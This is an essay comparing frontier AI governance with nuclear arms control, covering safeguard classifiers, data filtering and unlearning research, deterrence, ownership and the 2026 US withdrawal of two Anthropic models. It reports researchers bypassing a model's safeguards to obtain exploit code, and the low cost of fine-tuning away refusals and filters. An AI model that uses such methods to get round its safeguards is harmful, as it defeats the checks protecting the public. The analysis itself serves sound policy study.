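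A week later, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough to release Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, and diverted them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Selected cyberdefenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

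The classifiers separated harmful requests from harmless ones only roughly, especially in biology. Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow block on questions about bioweapons, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies, and did better than specialized protein models. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

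Tiered access has lasted beyond the first release. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access only for vetted organizations. This is a little like licensing people to handle plutonium, since the material stays dangerous and safety depends on who can reach it. Safety also depends on Anthropic keeping the model's weights on servers it controls.

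### The search for an equivalent of low-enriched fuel

Low-enriched uranium works well as reactor fuel but cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium enriched to 4.5 percent has already received about three quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent, so the barrier is weaker than it looks. But the last quarter still requires an enrichment plant, which few countries have. An equivalent AI model would do nearly all the useful civilian work but lack the dangerous ability, even for someone who had its weights, and adding that ability would be difficult.

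Even with nuclear technology, civilian and military uses could be only partly separated. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee hoped to "denature" both uranium and plutonium so that they would work in reactors but not readily in bombs. Diluting uranium with uranium-238 achieves this, but no comparable method worked for plutonium. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

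The usual safeguard in AI is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying ability in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, or fine-tune it, until it complies. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a few hundred steps can be enough, at negligible cost. Separate classifiers are even easier to defeat, because whoever has the weights can run the model without them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker is present, so that scientists can still benefit from the knowledge. A company could control the marker on its own servers, but not in a model that others could download.

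A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They used another AI model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training data. A gentler version used a second check in the final phase of training to restore some harmless documents.

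The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one. In a harder version, which scored each answer without showing the model the options, they performed at about chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with 305 million tokens of relevant text, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards.

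But filtered models still did well on questions when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, and a web search tool could also supply such a text. Adding a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic largely blocked this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The experiment also used small models and fairly harmless questions, so it did not directly test whether filtering would stop a model from helping with a real weapon.

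Ten thousand steps are also cheap to run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the biology datasets and tests they used, and expect truly dangerous material to require more expertise. The remaining barrier is therefore mostly a shortage of specialized data, which is a real obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a state with its own weapons scientists.

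Specialized biological models show the same weakness. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but lost almost no performance on other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. Even for the largest model, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance.

Newer methods remove knowledge more thoroughly or make it harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model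 to get worse at medical text. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $80 repair, it would cost about $1,600, which is too little to deter a government.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that comes closest to an enrichment plant making two grades of uranium. The method confines unwanted knowledge to certain weights, which the developer can delete, so a single training run yields one version with the dual-use ability and one without. So far the experiments have removed knowledge of Spanish and knowledge of biology learned from Wikipedia, which is a long way from removing the ability to help with a weapon.

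None of these methods is yet an equivalent of low-enriched fuel, though filtering partly works in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works there because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. The ability to hack looks much harder to filter out. If it grows out of general skill at coding and reasoning, as it did in Mythos Preview, removing everything that contributed to it would also remove much of what makes the model useful.

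### What a country would give up

A country that renounced nuclear weapons could keep most of the civilian benefits of nuclear technology. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and kept its nuclear power station near Cape Town. Most countries in the NPT have never run a power reactor. People expected more from nuclear energy in the 1950s, when Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter. But even a country that shared his hopes could buy reactor fuel abroad without learning to make bomb material. Klyman and Piliero cite American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to separate civilian from military use in this way.

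A government that renounced frontier AI would give up much more than one that renounced nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 updated a 50-million-line codebase for the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Mythos 5 produced strong drug design candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. A government could not keep these benefits while giving up the military uses, because both come from the same models.

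How much a country loses depends on what it gives up. If it stopped at the current frontier, it could keep using the models it already had and would lose only further gains. It would lose even less by restricting only particular uses. For example, few Fable 5 sessions triggered the classifiers, so most users lost little, although biologists lost a good deal. Vaynman and Volpe also think that when a technology falls in the dead zone, states may do better to regulate behavior than to limit capabilities. But other states can then respond only after a violation has done its damage, which may be too late if the violation is an attack on a power grid.

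## Weapons kept unused and systems used all the time

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945, yet nine states keep nuclear weapons at great expense because the weapons can serve their main purpose, deterrence, without being exploded. A government can therefore often promise not to fire its nuclear weapons and still have most of what it wanted from them. A government that stopped using AI would lose most of AI's benefits, because an AI model does nothing until somebody runs it.

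### How an unused weapon works

Brodie thought armed forces would now exist to avert wars because no victory would be worth the destruction that retaliation would bring. Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that an aggressor who had to fear retaliation would suffer more destruction even in victory than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough to deter an aggressor. But Brodie added that the bomb would clearly encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of substantial retaliation.

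In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it to take or hold something directly. The power to hurt works through the victim's choices, and Schelling argued that it is most successful when held in reserve, because the expectation of more pain changes behavior. The victim has to know what the threatener wants and believe that complying will prevent the harm. In 1847 American forces took Mexico City with little destruction, partly because the Mexican government had seen them shell Veracruz.

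Schelling drew another contrast that bears on AI, between strength and the power to hurt. A country's strength matters relative to its opponent's, so two countries cannot both overpower each other. Both can still have the power to hurt, because one side's power to hurt does little to reduce the other's.

Fear of retaliation explains why nuclear states have not bombed one another, but it explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. Tannenwald (1999) called deterrence a wrong or incomplete explanation of non-use in *The Nuclear Taboo* and proposed that a moral norm had also restrained American leaders. That norm was not inevitable. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

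*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo consists of the belief that first use is wrong, not just the record of non-use. A single detonation would clearly violate it, but it does not forbid states to own nuclear weapons or prepare to use them.

Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo is more than another name for caution, because the American government resisted the norm for years while a global protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons promoted it. This is good evidence that the taboo did not simply serve the strongest states, but weaker evidence that it stopped a leader from using nuclear weapons in any particular case, since a merely cautious leader would often have behaved the same way.

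### Ellsberg's objection

Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, denied that nuclear weapons had gone unused. In Ehrlich's film *An Ordinary Insanity*, recorded near the end of his life, he compared them to a gun. He said that someone who points a gun in a confrontation is using it, and that the best outcome for that person is to prevail without firing. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* documents 25 times that American presidents from Truman to Clinton threatened to use nuclear weapons first.

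The objection is right about the word "use", but a threat and a detonation are different uses. A state can threaten with the same warhead for decades but explode it only once. Ellsberg and Schelling describe the same mechanism, and both think it works best when nobody fires. A more accurate claim is that most of the value of nuclear weapons does not require detonating them.

We can also learn little about how well the threats worked from how many were made. President Eisenhower's administration hinted at nuclear attack in 1953 to end the Korean War, but Stalin's death that March may have mattered more to the armistice. President Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert in 1969, partly to pressure North Vietnam through Moscow, but got no concession.

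Ellsberg's objection is a stronger challenge to the idea that unused weapons are harmless. In 1979 someone fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live American warning system, and it looked real. Keeping the weapons ready is also expensive. Ellsberg cited an estimate of $1.7 trillion for modernizing the American arsenal and considered even that too low.

### AI is valuable when people run it

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). More than 35 million people a week used its tools for office work and programming, and 2.5 million businesses used its products. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that more than 100 million ChatGPT users were paying by December, up from just over 50 million individual subscribers in February.

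Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, a gain of 350 million in a year. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that traffic through Google's programming interface, which lets other companies build on its models, had grown 40 percent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

Having many users does not by itself give AI strategic value, since asking a chatbot for a recipe does not change what states can do to one another. But heavy use brings in money that companies can spend on chips and research. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income roughly tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Strong demand for AI drove the growth, although the division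 also sells ordinary storage and computing. In a statement on its strategy, OpenAI argues that its advantages compound because revenue from growing adoption pays for further research and infrastructure. This mechanism is plausible, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in promoting it.

AI companies use their models to write code for their next models, so a company that stopped using its own models would have to hire people to do that work or do less of it.

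In Schelling's terms, AI today is much more like strength than like the power to hurt. It helps its owner get things done, and its military value depends heavily on what opponents have.

A country that abstains from AI loses the benefits of using it each day. It may also improve more slowly. Suppose a country that uses AI freely doubles its capability every four months, because revenue and AI-written code speed up its research, while one that abstains does so every six months. If they start level, the first will be twice as capable as the second after one year, four times after two years and eight times after three. A nuclear state that goes three years without exploding a bomb suffers no comparable loss. Its warheads need maintenance, since the tritium in many designs decays by about 5 percent a year, but firing some of them would not improve the rest.

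An abstaining country's daily loss is more certain than its slower improvement, because Google had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October. If using AI did not speed up research at all, through either revenue or labor, the ratio would stay constant. The abstaining country could also narrow the gap if it managed to copy its rival's models.

### Hidden flaws in software

Offensive hacking is harder to classify. An attacker can break in through a flaw that the software's maker has not found, but each attack risks revealing the flaw. A victim who investigates may work out how the attacker got in and tell the maker, who can then fix it. Governments therefore have a reason to save the most useful flaws they know of for important targets, much as they hold weapons in reserve.

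But a hidden flaw can also lose its value while nobody uses it. Suppose someone else has a 2 percent chance each month of finding and fixing it, and each attack has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If its owner never uses it, it has a 62 percent chance of still working after two years. If the owner uses it five times in those two years, the chance falls to about 20 percent.

A software flaw kept secret for use in attacks can also leak. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before an outside group obtained the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

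AI could help defenders find hidden flaws much sooner. If their models raised the monthly chance of discovery from 2 to 10 percent, an unused flaw would have only about an 8 percent chance of staying hidden for two years. An attacker saving the flaw would then have more reason to use it soon. Ellsberg worried about a similar but more urgent pressure in nuclear forces. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in fixed silos that Russia could destroy, so a president who receives a warning may have only minutes to launch them or risk losing them.

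The AI model that finds the flaws does not wear out in the same way, because its owner can run it again to find new flaws when others fix the old ones. In that respect, it is more like a weapons factory than a weapon. A government can therefore hold back particular attacks while running the model constantly. It loses little by waiting to attack as long as the model keeps finding new flaws, but it would lose a great deal by switching the model off.

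### A taboo, a pledge and a cap

Nuclear weapons had been used in only one war when the taboo against using them developed. AI has no comparable record of non-use to protect, since more than a billion people use it. Tannenwald describes two moral views that competed in the early nuclear age. One held that a weapon is morally neutral and should be judged by how people use it, while the other condemned any use. The second prevailed for nuclear weapons, but the first suits AI better because most uses of AI are harmless.

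Nobody has used superintelligence yet, so it might seem a better candidate for a taboo, but the taboo would have to cover building it as well as using it. The nuclear taboo allows states to build the weapon, whereas developers have to run an AI model to train and test it, so they could hardly build a superintelligence without using it. A taboo that covered building would be more like the widespread bans on human reproductive cloning.

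A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an opponent uses them first. China made one in 1964 and can keep it while still deterring a nuclear attack. A state that relies on threatening first use would have to give up that threat, which helps explain why the United States has never made the pledge. During the Cold War, it wanted the Soviet Union to fear a nuclear response even to a non-nuclear invasion of Western Europe.

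A no-first-use pledge makes little sense for AI in general. Every major power already uses AI, and a country that waited for a rival to go first would get nothing from its models until then. Governments could make a narrower pledge, such as not to be the first to use AI to attack another country's power grid. They would give up much less, although they might struggle to prove who had broken the pledge.

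Limits on stockpiles also depend on warheads remaining unused, in storage or on missiles. The New START treaty, in force from 2011 to 2026, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both could accept a cap because extra warheads would have made relatively little difference, as Brodie had expected in 1946.

A cap on stored AI models would achieve almost nothing, because a country can run any number of copies from one file. A cap on running copies would have more effect, but it would work like a limit on a country's workforce. Each copy does work its owner wants done, so the cap would restrict medical research along with missile design. A country near the limit would lose output every day, whereas a country that retires its least useful warheads may lose almost nothing.

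### Uses that states can give up

Restraint makes more sense for particular uses of AI than for AI as a whole. It is easiest when a use offers a government little that it wants and could harm the government itself. The 2024 Biden-Xi statement on keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control is an example. Neither leader had much reason to hand those decisions to a machine, and both countries can still use AI elsewhere in their armed forces.

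A false alarm in 1983 illustrates the danger they wanted to avoid. A Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. By Ellsberg's account, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, so human control doesn't guarantee the right decision, but it leaves room for someone to distrust the machine. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, and an outsider could hardly check whether an officer was exercising judgment or simply approving a computer's recommendation.

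Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are harder to restrict because armed forces see large benefits in them. In November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva decided to begin drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write them, and that governments left open whether they would be binding. The United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

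Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, while leaving general-purpose models on the market. But the act exempts military and national security uses, so it offers little evidence of what rival states would give up.

History gives some reason to expect this pattern. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) argues that states have repeatedly given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never ones they still valued. Often a newer weapon had taken over the old one's role, as with zeppelins and dreadnoughts. By this reasoning, the Biden-Xi statement was easy to agree to because humans already made nuclear launch decisions, but a ban on autonomous weapons will be difficult until something else can do the same work equally well.

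The rule is hard to test because our only evidence that a state stopped valuing a weapon may be that it gave the weapon up. South Africa dismantled its bombs after the threats it feared had receded, and did not replace them. Biological weapons, another of Williams's examples, also show that a promise to disarm can be false. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its program.

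Williams applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents or a capability invented by an AI agent might take over some of their functions, such as deterring attacks, conferring prestige and destroying deeply buried targets. States might then give up nuclear weapons willingly. But Williams warns that the replacements could be more usable, less humane and increasingly outside human control, so a world without nuclear weapons would not necessarily be better.

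## Private companies instead of a state project

A government can promise not to use its nuclear weapons because it owns them. From 1946 the United States government also owned the factories that made them and, by law, all the plutonium in the country. Frontier AI, by contrast, belongs to companies, which pay for it with money from investors and customers. Until the summer of 2026, American companies largely decided for themselves when to release it.

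### How the government controlled the bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but private firms did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the plants at Hanford, in Washington State, that produced plutonium. Union Carbide operated a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium. Because critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, it asked only for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Neither company owned the plants or could sell their output to anyone else, and most of the workers did not know what they were making.

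Congress made state ownership permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, though it replaced the Army with a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act also defined "restricted data" as all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission had decided that publication was safe. This information was secret even if no official had classified it, so in principle the restriction covered new ideas from a physicist working alone. Even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, lost access to restricted data.

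The secrecy rule lasted longer than the act. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no access to classified documents. A judge blocked the article for six months, until other people published similar information and the government dropped the case.

State ownership of nuclear technology weakened once the technology had a commercial use. Congress allowed companies to own reactors under license in 1954 and to own the fuel in 1964, but the weapons remained state property.

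### What private ownership changes

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026, according to Derek Thompson's *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026). A company with this much revenue does not depend on Congress for its budget. It also has a reason to sell its product widely, unlike a bomb contractor with a single customer. A company can resist this incentive, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview in April, but it usually gives up revenue by doing so and may lose customers to a competitor.

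Rivals also learn more from a product launch than they could from a weapons program. The US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, within days of bombing Nagasaki, but officials had first chosen what to leave out. An AI company that launches a model typically publishes the model's price, test scores and a long safety report, and lets anyone who pays query it. This lets outsiders find dangerous flaws and competitors learn what is possible.

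Security is also looser at private AI companies than it was in the Manhattan Project. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that AI companies keep vital equipment and staff outside secure government sites, where both are easier to spy on or sabotage. Manhattan Project scientists lived at guarded sites, and censors at Los Alamos read their mail. Soviet spies still got in, so state control doesn't guarantee security, but a company that hires internationally and works out of ordinary offices starts with fewer defenses.

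Private ownership also makes it less clear whom a threat or a treaty should address. During the Cold War, each superpower threatened the government that owned the other side's weapons. Today, it is unclear whether Washington would treat it as an attack on the country if a foreign state hacked an American AI company, poisoned its training data or killed one of its scientists. Rehman sees this uncertainty as a potential gap in American deterrence and suggests that the government publicly declare certain AI laboratories off limits. A company might also start a crisis on its own, for example by hacking a competitor with ties to a foreign government.

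Private development of AGI complicates treaties because a government that does not know what its companies have built cannot accurately declare it to anyone else. Soviet and American negotiators bargained over nuclear arsenals that their own governments understood in detail.

### Authority to launch and authority to release

Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch with the power of the heads of frontier AI companies to release models that could eventually contribute to harm on a similar scale. Gibbons finds the analogy useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans in a poll were uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

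Gibbons also notes that a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a release does harm later, when other people misuse the model. That delay leaves time to correct a mistake. A president cannot recall a missile, but a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Publishing a model's weights is closer to a launch in this respect, because nobody can take back the copies.

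A chief executive's authority is also less secure than a president's. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could overrule a chief executive's decision to release a model.

### The government steps in

The first major clash of 2026 was over how the government could use a model it was buying. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) describes how the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas DuPont had no comparable power to set terms for the use of its plutonium. The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, using a legal power Congress had created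 with Chinese equipment makers in mind.

In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to new models for security testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order stated that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing.

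Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

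The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it then gave eight other models the same exploit task and all of them succeeded, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is the company's own account of a dispute in which it had a large stake, but if it is accurate, the withdrawal did very little to limit access to such capabilities.

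The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. On the same day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

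OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and does not reach Chinese developers. On September 29, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

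### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system in which the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so we can't infer much from its consent about what it would have done without a threat.

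The evidence is strongest on timing. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and blamed it on the government's request, and OpenAI then waited for approval. The evidence on standards is thin because hardly anyone outside the government and the companies knows what the standards are. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

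The legal basis for mandatory licensing is weak as well. Just Security argued in June that licensing would need authorization from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would otherwise quickly stop it. But if a company complies instead of suing, the courts have no case to decide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June order as the worst version of licensing because it came after the model's release and followed no agreed threshold.

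Even if Conner's description is accurate, the current system is far from that of 1946. The government can delay a release and sometimes reverse one, but it doesn't own the models or pay for most of the research, and no rule automatically makes new AI research secret. It also controls only models that American companies keep on their own servers.

Still, the June order weakens one of the contrasts with nuclear weapons. Anthropic shut off two models for customers around the world within hours of the order, which gives foreign governments negotiating with Washington less reason to doubt that American officials can make their companies comply with an agreement. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

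### Nationalization and an AGI Manhattan Project

People use "Manhattan Project" for different policies. The congressional commission that recommended one in 2024 wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, which would have left them in private hands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a much more drastic version, in which the government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. It suggests that the president might be able to do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to accept defense contracts.

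That law may not authorize a takeover. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Full nationalization would probably need Congress. Takeovers do have wartime precedents, however. Rehman mentions that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and that the government took control of merchant shipping in the Second World War.

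In 1942 the US government had to organize the bomb project because no company would have paid for a weapon it could not sell. AI companies have ample funding, so a state project would have to offer something other than money. Its supporters cite security, coordination and public authority.

One argument for a single state project is security, since a guarded project would have fewer places to attack and no public launches for rivals to study. Another is coordination, since safety measures slow down whichever company adopts them. Patel opposes a takeover but accepts that this is a real problem, because a company that limits dangerous uses or slows recursive self-improvement gains little if its competitors don't. A single project would remove the pressure to skip safety measures within the country, though not between countries.

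The argument that the state should have authority over AGI draws most directly on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared leaving superintelligence to a startup with leaving Uber to improvise the atomic bomb. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. AI companies have invited this argument by making the comparison themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why the comparison should justify export controls but not state ownership. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that can make cars, scooters and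 nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. This explains why a government would not want to shut AI development down, but it does not settle who should own it.

Patel argues that AI resembles industrialization more than a nuclear bomb, which does only one thing. Industrialization transformed the whole economy and also produced aerial bombing and chemical weapons. Free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses rather than giving the government command of every factory. Patel would treat AI the same way, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

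This is right about peacetime, but democracies have gone much further in war. The United States stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and converted the factories to make tanks and aircraft. Banning harmful uses is also a weaker safeguard when a single user can do enormous damage before anyone enforces the ban. Patel's comparison is therefore a good argument against permanent state ownership of the whole industry, but a weaker one against emergency powers or testing before release.

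Patel also argues that no single company controls the technology. If one refuses the government's terms, officials can buy from half a dozen others. He expects many developers to match today's frontier within a year, but agrees that a company on course for a lead nobody could overcome should not stay private. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about how concentrated AI will become.

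Patel also doubts that the government would be a better owner. Officials could stretch a term like "threat to national security" to cover a model that refused to help with surveillance. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the government had already threatened Anthropic with the supply chain designation and the Defense Production Act over contract terms. Nationalization would also worsen the problem that Gibbons describes, because release decisions that several chief executives now make separately could pass to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear launch.

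A crash program would also use up time that Gibbons thinks the government needs to prepare for advanced AI, and it might lead rivals to start their own.

A merger of the leading companies could also eventually leave the state project with less compute than one company would have had on its own. Suppose three companies have equal compute and each triples it every year. Merging them would give the project three times as much as any one company has, which is a lead of one year's growth. Suppose also that the project stops selling to the public, and Congress pays only for a doubling each year. After n years the project would have 3 × 2^n times one company's original compute, while a company left alone would have had 3^n times that amount. The project would fall behind after about 2.7 years. It would keep its lead for longer if it moved compute from customers to research, or if Congress spent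 more. Still, people who expect superintelligence within two or three years have a much better reason to favor a merger than people who expect it in ten.

### What wartime secrecy achieved

The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the American public and most of Congress for three years. Harry Truman received a full briefing only on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. But Soviet spies learned the secret. Hatz reviews a study of this spying by Ord, who expected even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos to leak its key ideas at a similar rate.

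Ord's argument is about ideas, which people can carry in their heads. A state project might protect model weights better than ideas, because weights are a large file that can only be taken out over a network or on a storage device. That would keep rivals from running the project's best model for a while, but not from learning how to build their own.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organization and the trust that cooperation with others requires. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons American support for international control of the bomb weakened after the war. There was a similar problem inside the Manhattan Project. In July 1945, about 70 of its scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition went up through official channels and never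 reached him. He might well have ignored it, but the project's secrecy let its managers decide which objections he would see.

A secret AI project would lose outside critics as well as internal ones. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic had released it. A secret project would have to rely on its own staff for that scrutiny, and their careers might depend on good results.

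### What is left of the prescription

State ownership made sense for the bomb because it had no commercial market, and the government could keep exclusive control of the materials and plants needed to build it. AI has a huge market, and several companies and countries can already build it. Full nationalization is therefore a poor plan for frontier AI today, though the case for it would be stronger if one company pulled far ahead and superintelligence were close.

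Governments can get much of the security and coordination of a state project without running one. Rehman describes a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre in which companies would give officials more insight into their models and faster access to them. In return, the companies could receive intelligence about foreign spies, or the use of federal sites with enough power for large data centers. Congress could also apply the same safety rules to every company, as it did for private reactors in 1954. Conner wants any power to block a model to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if it rests on a clear law and technical evidence.

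These substitutes depend on officials knowing when a company is pulling ahead. The June 2 order ties the government's 30 days of access to the date a developer plans to share a model with outside partners. A company that used its best model only internally, to build the next one, would have no such date.

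## Copying, stealing and releasing model weights

In June 2026, the US government could make Claude Fable 5 unavailable within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the model's weights. A copy held by someone else would have kept working.

Economists call a good "rival" if one owner's possession of it prevents another's. A warhead is rival, but a file of model weights is not, because copying it leaves the original in place. Excludability, or how far an owner can deny others access, is a separate property. A company can exclude others from its weights while it keeps them secret, but after a leak it can no longer deny access to anyone who has the file. The company's own model still works as well as before, so it loses only the advantage of being the sole holder.

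### What follows from copying

An inspector can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing it, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, so the company has to detect the copying itself, perhaps from unusual network traffic. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

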